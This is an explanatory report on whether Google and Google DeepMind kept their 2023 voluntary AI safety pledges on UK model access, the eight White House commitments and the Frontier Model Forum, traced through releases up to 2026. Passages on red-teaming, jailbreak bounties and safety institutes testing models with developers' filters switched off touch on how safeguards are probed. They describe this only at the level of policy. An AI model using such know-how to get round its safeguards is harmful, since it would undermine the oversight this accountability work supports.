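# Google DeepMind's voluntary safety commitments in 2023

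## What was pledged in June and July 2023, and how to judge it

On three occasions in June and July 2023, Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, made voluntary commitments on the safety of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best then available. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. On 12 June, Google DeepMind promised the UK government early or priority access to its models for safety research. On 21 July, Google accepted eight commitments that the White House had brokered with seven companies. On 26 July, Google co-founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

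Google DeepMind was only weeks old at the time of these pledges. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported on 20 April that Google was merging DeepMind with the Brain team of Google Research to keep from falling behind its rivals. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in a message to staff, which Google DeepMind published, that the changes would speed up progress and help the company build more capable systems safely.

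OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) describes a surge of investment in tools that write convincing text and produce images, and growing worry about deception and disinformation. Neither Britain nor the United States had a binding AI law, so companies' promises served in place of one. *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (The Next Web, 2023) reports that the British government's white paper proposed flexible principles under existing regulators, with no fixed AI law and no dedicated regulator. In the United States, the Biden administration was still hoping for legislation from Congress.

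### The three texts

As far as the public can see, the UK pledge is one sentence in a speech. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He mentioned the pledge alongside a £100 million taskforce, and said its purpose was to help build better evaluations and understand the systems' opportunities and risks.

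So the wording comes from the prime minister, who received the promise, and the announcement does not include the laboratory's own account of the terms. The trade publication Tech Monitor asked all three companies that day how access would work. Only Anthropic replied, expressing general support, according to the New Statesman's republished version of the article. A week later, The Next Web wrote that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

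Sunak did not say which models he meant, who in government would receive them, how deep the access would go or when the arrangement would end. "Early" suggests access for an outside tester before public release, but "priority" could mean only access ahead of others after release. Because the two words were joined by "or", a company could satisfy the pledge either way. The government body that now does this testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), did not exist until November 2023.

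The American pledge has a much fuller text, spread across two White House documents. President Biden's administration announced it in a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the signatories. A companion document of about three pages, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), gives the detailed wording. In the fact sheet, the companies promise internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release, but only the longer document limits which systems this covers. Quoting the fact sheet alone makes the promise look wider than the one the companies accepted in detail, so the longer document is the one to judge them by.

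Google signed as a whole company. Its endorsement, *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, covers Search, Translate and Maps as well as AI research. Google also made the pledge of 26 July as a whole company. Google's *Frontier Model Forum* reproduces that pledge, a joint announcement by the four founding companies, with a statement from Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent, Alphabet. Most of the announcement describes what the new Forum would do over the coming year, and little of it covers what each founder owed the Forum. Judging Google therefore requires separating the Forum's output from Google's share in it.

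Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, which are both the laboratory's main work and Google's main models. A promise by either Google or the laboratory therefore covers them, which makes the difference between the two less important.

*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, found no enforcement or compliance mechanism in the White House announcement. It said the commitments could still be enforced indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices and has treated broken public promises as deception.

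Another firm, Kelley Drye, made the point more strongly in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*. The FTC had brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary data-transfer schemes, and it judges a promise by the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, so vague wording protects a company only partly. Kelley Drye also conceded that the commitments leave "wiggle room" and in places describe what the companies already did. Both firms were describing a power the FTC could use, which is much weaker than a penalty written into the pledge. That power also covers only statements that mislead consumers, and a promise to give a foreign government access to models may not qualify.

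### Which models, and for how long

Under the longer White House document, commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. PaLM 2 was Google's own leading model, so the model-specific promises never covered the system Google was offering to the public on the day it signed. Davis Wright Tremaine said they applied only to the next generation.

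Whether a model is in scope depends on the pledge's own wording, in which "current" is ambiguous. It could mean current in July 2023, which would fix the bar, or current at a model's own release, so that a model counts only if it beats everything then on the market. The named examples favour a fixed bar, and that is the better reading, but it has the odd result of covering small, cheap models that eventually passed the level of GPT-4 without being anywhere near the frontier of their day. The duty to publish reports excludes some of these because it covers only "significant" public releases, though nobody defined "significant".

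The dispute hardly matters for the largest models. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in March 2025, was almost certainly in scope. Google advertised that the model led common benchmarks by meaningful margins, which would put it in scope whether the threshold is fixed or moving.

Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the clause when eight more companies signed in September 2023. The new wording compares a model with the signing company's own most advanced model instead of the industry frontier. Only the September wording would cover a Google model better than PaLM 2 but weaker than GPT-4. Google signed in July, so the July wording is the fair one to judge it by.

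The scope clause does not limit some of the eight commitments. For example, the promise to prioritise research on societal risks is not tied to a particular model, so Google can keep or break it whatever models it releases.

In the other clause, the companies say they intend the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Without it, Google could argue that its pledge to the Biden administration lapsed when that administration ended in January 2025, so no later model should be judged by it. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the companies' commitments. Federal regulation hasn't replaced them either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how, up to March 2026, the federal government worked to remove regulation it saw as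 a burden on AI, while states kept passing their own AI laws.

The clause does not specify whose regulations count, so it is debatable whether a state law or the European Union's AI Act could end the pledge. But the document presents the commitments as part of an American programme of new laws and oversight, and a patchwork of state rules is a poor match for all eight of them. The better reading is that the pledge was still in effect in December 2026, though a defender of Google could fairly reply that "intend" is a weak verb.

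The UK sentence has neither clause. Read literally, it covers all the laboratory's models indefinitely, which is surely more than anyone meant. British law may yet supersede it. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported in October that the government had tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms. That was a proposal, and it does not change what Google DeepMind owed under its promise in the meantime. The Forum announcement defines frontier models much as the White House did, and its work programme covers one year.

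### From wording to verdict

To judge a pledge fairly, a reader first checks its exact wording, then whether it covers the model or act in question. The reader then works out what evidence to expect if the company had complied. Searching for that evidence is worthwhile only after these steps, and it leads to one of four findings.

| Finding | What the public record has to show |
|---|---|
| Kept | The promised act took place, for a model in scope, when the promise called for it |
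| Kept late or in part | The act took place after it was due, or covers only some of what the company promised |
| Broken | The act was due and did not take place |
| Cannot be told from public evidence | The record fits both compliance and breach |

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how the steps work. The White House text commits companies to publishing reports on significant releases, including their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Developers usually do this in a model card, which describes a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. When Nolan and Kahn wrote on 9 April 2025, the model had been public for about two weeks without a card, and critics called this a breach. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release.

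"Late" describes Google's handling of this promise more fairly than "kept" or "broken". The White House text sets no deadline, which allows a more lenient reading, but its stated reason for the reports is that people should understand the systems they use, and people were using this one from the first day. Whether Google also kept the promise only in part depends on what the six pages contain.

Someone searching for evidence of compliance can easily mistake silence for a breach. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if its own published documents showed compliance. A zero can mean that the company did nothing, or that it acted but published no proof. They acknowledge this, and note that only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish anything.

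Companies can also have decent reasons for withholding details. One commitment, for example, is to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and a developer could weaken its defences by describing them in full.

A company's silence proves a breach only if the company had promised to disclose the information. In April 2025, Google's spokesperson did not address questions from Nolan and Kahn about whether Britain's AISI had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, a spokesperson told Nolan that AISI and other outside testers check Google's models, including Gemini 2.5. Anyone who had recorded a refusal of access in April would have had to withdraw it. However, the quoted statement gave no dates, so it does not settle whether AISI had the model before the public did.

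The opposite error is to credit the company for work it did before it made the pledges. Google's *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, an undated account evidently from the months after the White House meeting, presents the commitments as building on work that began in 2014. Some of the entries are new, such as a test version of SynthID, a tool for watermarking AI-generated images. Others are much older, including Google's 2018 AI Principles and protein-structure prediction by DeepMind's AlphaFold system, which Sunak had already praised in his June speech.

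Work that began before the pledge can still be evidence that a company kept it. If a company promises to run a reward scheme for people who report flaws, and it already runs one, it keeps the promise by carrying on. But the existing scheme doesn't show that the promise changed anything, which is a separate question and far harder to answer. Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose how their conduct differs from what they would have done without the pledge. Their own searches, however, reached back to the start of 2023, so they could include half a year of work from before the pledge.

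### Where the parties stand

In August 2025, a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and stood by its testing and reporting.

*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, contends that the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro violated commitments to governments and the public, and 60 UK lawmakers signed the group's open letter. The charge rests on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Those commitments are separate from the 2023 pledges and worded differently, so breaching them would not by itself breach anything from 2023. Other critics did invoke the White House pledge. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that the gaps in safety reporting at several laboratories were particularly disappointing because the companies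 had volunteered to report.

Some researchers doubt that the text of the commitments can support a verdict. Wang and colleagues found that it contains no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough, such as what would count as satisfactory protection of children. Two of them independently scored 16 companies on all 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 results, about 76%. Vague wording was a main source of the disagreements. This is a real objection to some of the eight commitments but a weaker one to others. Two people can agree on whether Google published a report, when it did so, and whether the report includes the results of adversarial testing, even if they may never agree on whether Google has done enough to advance privacy.

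## Access to models for UK safety research

Sunak promised "early or priority access", and the companies largely did not explain the phrase when Tech Monitor asked how the access would work. It can mean at least three things. The weakest is priority access, which gives safety researchers quicker or deeper access than ordinary users get, even if only after release. A stronger meaning is early access, before release. The most demanding is testing of every major model, with enough time for the company to act on the results before release. Priority access alone would be enough to keep the pledge. The June speech did not promise tests of every model, although by 2026 a minister was describing something close to that.

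### The Bletchley promise

At first the government had too few AI researchers to do much with deep access. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair recalls that the science department employed one AI researcher in June 2023. The taskforce Sunak had announced became AISI in November 2023, and by May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

Sunak made a stronger announcement in November 2023, at the AI summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. He said governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". This removed the ambiguity of the June announcement, but no agreed text ever appeared. According to the government's press release, both sides recognised that they had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment. Recognising that role did not commit a company to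 hand over each new model.

In April 2024 Politico reported that the promise had largely not been kept. According to a summary of the story in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, Google DeepMind had shared its models with AISI before deployment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute a chance to test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called testing before deployment a nice idea that was very hard to implement. Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should answer only to American rules, and other people at the laboratories worried about leaked trade secrets and slower releases.

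Readers of the newsletter questioned the story, and one suspected that Politico had got the commitment wrong, since nobody could produce a good source for it. The newsletter's author replied that some verbal agreement was likely, because the companies had not denied one when reporters asked, but conceded that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific written commitments. The author also quoted a press account in which eight companies, including Google DeepMind, agreed to "deepen" the access they had already given the taskforce. If that account is accurate, some access began within five months of the June pledge.

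The argument was about whether the other companies had broken a promise. Nobody disputed that Google DeepMind had given access, and AISI's report is consistent with Politico's. It mentions tests on one frontier model before deployment, which the Chancellor had announced in that year's Budget, but does not name the model. If Politico was right that only Google DeepMind had given access by April, the model was Google's. On this evidence, Google DeepMind did better than its rivals in the first year and did more than Sunak's wording required.

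### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's record was worse a year later. In August 2025 it told Nolan that AISI had checked Gemini 2.5, but did not say when. It told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing the model on 25 March. It also named three private testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

The March version was a public release, because Google had already opened it to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in April that the model was "experimental", and that Google released such versions in a limited way to collect feedback before the production launch. She was explaining the missing safety report, but Google could make the same weak argument to excuse AISI's late access.

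Google did not give AISI access to the model before release, so AISI's results could not have influenced the decision to release it. AISI had priority access only if it received something the public did not, such as a version without safety filters or help from Google's engineers. TIME's report does not describe the terms. Even if AISI received nothing extra, Google would not clearly have broken the June pledge, which promised access "to models" but did not say all models. Google did fall short of what Sunak announced at Bletchley, though that announcement may not have bound the company.

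Ministers did not publicly criticise the company at the time. When asked in July 2025 about Google's conduct over the model, Clark said in *Google*, a written answer to Parliament (Clark, 2025), that the government expected companies to stand by the separate commitments they had made in Seoul. The minister added that AISI was continuing to talk with Google DeepMind and other developers about their safety frameworks.

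### Gemini 3

Google itself announced the access to its next major model, Gemini 3. Pichai introduced the model on 18 November 2025 in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, which reported that Google had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". Here, "early" almost certainly means before release. The post does not give the length or depth of the access.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) does not mention AISI or any other outside tester. It describes red-teaming by specialists from outside the model's development team, and refers readers to a longer safety report for more on the most severe risks.

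Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside testing by "specialist independent groups". The groups chose their own methods and tested "a similar earlier version" of the model. For chemical and biological weapons, they found that the model might save trained users time but gave less skilled users little help, and sometimes made them worse off. For radiological and nuclear risks, they rated the model's potential for misuse as moderate, the second-lowest of four levels.

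According to the report, Google used these findings in judging that the model had not reached any of the company's critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The people deciding on release therefore had outside results in time to use them. Testing an earlier version was a reasonable way to achieve this, but the outside findings apply to the released model only if Google was right that its capabilities had not materially changed, a judgement Google based on its own evaluations.

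It is unclear whether any of those findings came from AISI. The launch post lists AISI's early access separately from the independent assessments by Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, so the safety report may draw only on private testers. Google also held back Deep Think, a more powerful reasoning mode, for extra safety evaluations and comments from safety testers, and again did not say whether they included AISI. If Google's account is accurate, AISI received both priority and pre-release access. Public evidence does not show whether AISI had enough time for its results to make a difference.

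### The memorandum of December 2025

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published on 11 December, three weeks after the Gemini 3 launch, put a promise of access in writing, with Google DeepMind "providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". Liz Kendall, the science secretary, and Demis Hassabis signed it, and the contracting party is Google LLC. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding. It lasts 36 months, so it should run until about December 2028.

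The memorandum specifies who receives access and for how long, which Sunak had not. It keeps his word "priority" but drops "early". It also offers British scientists priority access to research tools such as AlphaEvolve and WeatherNext, where the phrase seems to mean getting access ahead of most other users and has nothing to do with testing before release. "Technical" may mean deeper access than a customer gets, but the memorandum does not define it. As written, Google's most formal promise to Britain commits the company to less than it said it had just done with Gemini 3.

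The access clause also appears in a passage about joint research, and both partners presented the new agreement as adding to existing tests. Google DeepMind's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says the company had worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its most capable models. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* likewise refers to existing work on frontier model testing over two years. Neither says when in a model's development the tests took place, so both are compatible with late access to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

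### What the minister told Parliament in 2026

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made the broadest official statement about access in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said Britain was the only country outside the United States able to evaluate closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, asked whether that meant all the models or some. Narayan said he did not know about the first generation, but "for the recent models we have evaluated all the core frontier models". He later described this as a first look "well before deployment".

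Narayan's statement is good evidence that Google did not make a habit of giving late access after Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it comes from the side that receives the models. But he named no model and did not define "recent" or "core". If Google's account to TIME is right, "recent" cannot extend back to March 2025. He was also defending the voluntary system to an MP who asked whether it was good enough, which gave him a reason to present it well.

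Maynard's main objection was that AISI has no legal power to demand models before release, which leaves Britain relying on the Americans to get safety right. He also doubted that the institute could fully test the models it did receive. He said AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a compressed testing window. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models, and offered the committee more detail. These were not Google models, but they show why access before release doesn't guarantee a useful test. Maynard also suggested to the minister that Britain could not stop a model from being released, and Narayan agreed. The developer therefore decides whether to act on AISI's results before a release.

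The evidence probably covers Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduced in February as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. It cannot cover Gemini 4 Argon, which came almost three months after the hearing. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google would withhold Argon from the public for now. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the first users were selected cybersecurity defenders in Google's Fairwind Program.

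A staged release like this makes it easier to give testers time, since AISI could receive a model after the first private users but before the public. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for weapons risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and another on work with other third parties. Those headings show that outsiders tested the model, but not whether AISI did or when, so Argon is not evidence that Google DeepMind kept or broke the pledge.

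### What outsiders cannot check

In January 2026 an MP or peer asked the government whether AISI had received the same access to other companies' latest models as Google DeepMind had given it for Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can. The questioner assumed Google's account of the Gemini 3 access was correct, and Narayan neither confirmed nor corrected it.

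AISI's own publications do not show whether Google gave it early access to models. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, UK AISI says that it has tested more than 30 models since its founding and that it had mostly shared results within government and with AI companies. That total does not help in judging Google. In an earlier written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) confirms that AISI tests models both before and after deployment, so even proof that it had tested a particular Gemini model would not show that it had early access.

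More openness is possible, as accounts of tests on other developers' models show. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the findings of a joint test by the British and American institutes, and states that they had access to the model for only "a limited period" before deployment. The depth of access matters as much as its length, because testers who face the same safety filters as customers may never see what the model can do. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes AISI's July 2026 tests of agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models. AISI switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full abilities. Outsiders would need that kind of detail for each Gemini release to properly judge the access Google gives.

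The government's reason for secrecy is strongest before a launch, when naming a model could reveal a company's plans. Details of a weakness could also help attackers long after release. But neither concern explains why the government cannot confirm when AISI received a model once that model is public. On the day Gemini 3 launched, Google itself disclosed that it had given early access, apparently without harm.

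A more likely explanation is that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, so the government has little to gain from publishing a list that shows which companies were late. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected in May 2024 that AISI could get models only with their developers' agreement. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves much to the company's judgement. Narayan himself called Britain's ability to get models for evaluation "very tenuous".

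## The eight commitments to the White House

Outsiders can check the American pledge more closely than the British one, because its text is detailed and researchers have scored the signatories against it. Wang and colleagues applied their 30 yes-or-no indicators to every company that had signed by July 2024, using what each had published about itself by 31 December 2024. For promises about particular models, they assessed each company's flagship model, which for Google was Gemini. When the two scorers disagreed, all four authors settled the score by discussion.

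Google met 23 of the 30 indicators, or 76.7%. It came third, behind OpenAI with 83.3% and Anthropic with 80%. The companies averaged about 53%.

| Commitment | Google's score | Points missed, and why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models (try to make them behave harmfully) with inside and outside testers | 67% (2 of 3) | Coverage of risks: the tests left out system interaction and tool use |
| 2. Share information on risks with companies and governments | 75% (3 of 4) | Sharing with government: Google described no lasting channel for non-public information |
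| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 33% (1 of 3) | Cybersecurity for weights: Google gave no information about Gemini. Insider threats: no clear sign of a detection programme for Gemini |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | 50% (1 of 2) | New bounties or prizes: Google only extended an existing scheme |
| 5. Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 100% (4 of 4) | None |
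| 6. Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 86% (6 of 7) | Adversarial testing: Google described outside tests but not their results |
| 7. Prioritise research on societal risks | 100% (4 of 4) | None |
| 8. Use frontier AI on society's greatest challenges | 67% (2 of 3) | Public understanding of AI: the researchers found no programme aimed at citizens |

### How firm the total is

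Two of Google's 23 points rest entirely on its membership of the Frontier Model Forum. Wang and colleagues credited Google with sharing information with other companies, and with belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, without evidence that Google itself had shared anything. Without those two points, Google has 21 of 30, or 70%. Google earned another point for joining such a body, which is fair because the commitment requires joining one.

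Google's only point for weight security is doubtful too. It earned the point for limiting access to staff with a business need, and the evidence appears to be a general account of how Google protects its production services. Cohere, a smaller AI company, had published a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure and sensitive tools but scored zero, on the grounds that securing infrastructure is not the same as securing weights. Under the same rule, Google would have scored zero for weight security, and its total without the Forum points would be 20.

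The scheme scores Google too harshly on reports of flaws. The White House text lets a company either create bounties, contests or prizes for AI weaknesses or add AI systems to an existing bounty programme. Google did the second, which was enough to meet the commitment, but lost half the marks because the study scores the two options separately. Full marks here would raise Google's original total to 24, or 80%.

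Google's score also depends on how the commitments are weighted. Public reporting supplies seven of the 30 indicators, and reports of flaws only two. If all eight commitments counted equally, Google would average 72%. Anthropic's lead over Google depends on the four watermarking points, all of which Anthropic received by default because it makes no audio or image models. Google earned them with SynthID and its work on industry standards. Without the default points, Anthropic has 20 of 26, or 76.9%, which practically ties it with Google.

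Google met somewhere between two-thirds and four-fifths of the indicators, but some of the points required little. It got one for reporting limitations because its Gemini technical report ends with a short section acknowledging that there are some, and another for protecting children because it had partnerships with Thorn and All Tech Is Human on child sexual abuse material. Wang and colleagues say they credited constructive steps even when a company also did something contradictory. The 100% for societal-risk research therefore means that Google had published evidence of some effort under each heading, not that the effort was enough.

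### Google's own account

Google's progress report is strongest on red-teaming. It lists a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference, where more than 2,000 people tested leading models, and a hackathon there for 30 expert bug hunters. It also describes an internal event that produced over 2,600 safety-focused conversations with a model.

There is much less evidence on the commitment to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Google cites the Forum, an industry framework on synthetic media, and a safety kiosk for Bard (its chatbot at the time) at a conference of state legislators.

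Google covers weight security and reports of flaws in a single list. It says it is developing internal standards and technical controls to protect its models' confidentiality, but describes no control already protecting the weights and gives no details on insider threats. Wang and colleagues quote a sentence from this part of the report, without naming Google, as an example of a broad claim without proof. Google also cites $12 million in rewards to security researchers, but it paid that money the year before, apparently in 2022, for flaws in its products generally.

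Google's latest example of public reporting is a midyear update on its AI Principles. The update is useful, but it covers the whole company, while the commitment calls for a report on each significant new model. Google's account therefore does little to fill the gaps that the researchers later found.

### The misses since 2024

The clearest change is in Google DeepMind's information sharing with the US government. In the study, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because both had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Google DeepMind now has an agreement with the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national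 security testing* (2026) dates the agreement to 5 May 2026 and says it covers evaluation before and after public release. Developers may also supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

This agreement would earn Google the missing point by the study's standard, though it does not show which models CAISI has tested. It also came later than the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which CAISI announced in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

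However, the original zero was arguably harsh. The commitment refers to governments in general, and Nolan and Kahn report that Google had given Britain's AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. The study's rules excluded press reports, so this access could not count unless Google had documented it.

Google's bounty scheme met the commitment in a narrow sense, as the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said a year after the pledge in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, whose author disclosed having a partner at Google DeepMind. The scheme excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and cases where a model helps with misuse. In October 2025 Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws, which would probably earn the missing point. But Google still does not pay for jailbreaks and directs people who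 find them to ordinary product feedback, even though the White House text gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of what a bounty should uncover.

Google has also begun to publish findings from outside testers, including findings on weapons risks in its Gemini 3 Pro safety report, which would probably earn it the point for adversarial testing. With the points for government and bounties, Google would reach 26 of 30 if nothing else had changed. Google DeepMind has published research on attacks that reach Gemini through the tools it uses, which fills part of the gap in red-teaming. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, so Google was not unusual in missing it.

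Google's public disclosures have changed least on weight security. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends stronger protection for weights as models reach dangerous capabilities, but it does not show who can access Gemini's weights today or how Google watches for theft by its own staff. Some secrecy is necessary, but Google could still disclose more. Anthropic earned the study's only point for insider threats just by indicating that it had a programme to address them.

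### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google received its 86% score for public reporting before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most disputed release. The July text covered that model. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), would also have covered it, because Google called it the company's most capable model yet.

Google released the model on 25 March 2025. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that a report was "forthcoming". The first model card appeared 22 days after the release and had only a brief section on safety tests, according to TIME. On 28 April Google updated it with a 17-page document on specific evaluations, which showed significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Nolan writes that a longer report followed in late June.

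A brief section on safety did little to fulfill a pledge to report safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The 34 days until the update are a more meaningful measure of the delay in reporting the safety evaluations.

Google defended the missing report by calling the release "experimental", but the White House text has no exemption for experimental releases. Google also opened the model to all free users, saying in a post on X that it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap". The label may not have reflected a technical difference, since PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes the "preview" version released alongside the first card as essentially the same model.

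Google also said it had already run the safety tests. If so, that supports its record on red-teaming but makes the missing report harder to excuse, because Google only needed to write up the results. Google had not announced a timetable that allowed for later reports, although one could reasonably argue for a rule giving companies an extra month, on the grounds that a same-day deadline would make safety staff rush and more time would produce better reports.

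A yes-or-no score for reporting safety evaluations does not show this kind of delay. Someone scoring the model on 10 April would have given Google zero, but by May would have given it the point. Scoring Google on whether it had published the evaluations by the day of release would have revealed the failure.

The open letter from 60 UK parliamentarians, published on 29 August 2025, is based on the separate Seoul commitments of May 2024, which TIME and Nolan both misdate to February. One of those commitments requires companies to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments help assess a model's risks. PauseAI argues that Google explicitly broke this commitment by not answering reporters' questions about government testing. It also says the late report violated the spirit of a promise to assess risks before deployment.

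The charge about outside testers is the stronger of the two, but it barely applies to the 2023 pledge. The White House text requires companies to disclose their red-teaming procedures, but not to name the testers. Meeting the letter's demands would still have helped with both pledges. The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name outside testers and say when they did their work.

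Other companies were also late. TIME notes that OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and that xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July.

Google seems to have avoided a similar delay with its next main models. It launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and published the Gemini 3 Pro model card that month, so any delay was under two weeks. It released both Gemini 3.1 Pro and its model card in February 2026. Google at first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted users. The reporting commitment covers only public releases, so it did not apply to that limited release, but Google has published a safety report for that model too.

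### Reporting law and the 2026 accord

Governments have since made some of this reporting compulsory. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to document new general-purpose models, and to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful ones. Most of that documentation goes to regulators and to businesses that build on the models, so it is less useful to the public than a good model card.

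California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closer to the White House promise and adds a deadline. By the day it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and says how far outside evaluators were involved. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not count a release made mainly to develop or evaluate a model as deployment, so a company could again argue that its release was experimental, though this would be hard to defend for a model open to hundreds of millions of people.

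The Trump administration has returned to voluntary promises. Google is one of six companies covered by the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor with enough access could examine what is missing from the public record, above all the protection of model weights. The scope of the audits is still unclear because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027.

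## The Frontier Model Forum

Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023 with four aims: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge about risks with governments and others, and support uses of AI for problems such as climate change and cancer. In the joint announcement, which Google published, the founders promised an advisory board "over the coming months", a charter, and arrangements for governance and funding. They planned to consult civil society and governments within weeks on the Forum's design. They also promised a public library of evaluations and benchmarks, and said other frontier developers could join if they met the criteria. The four companies made these promises jointly, so Google shares responsibility for the ones that were not kept.

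### Structure and members

In October 2023 the founders chose Chris Meserole as executive director, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. He had run the AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The Forum hired nobody else until March 2024 and spent its first year developing governing documents and policies, according to its first tax return, available on the data site Siviq. Members pay dues, and each appoints one director to the board. The founders therefore kept their promises on governance and funding.

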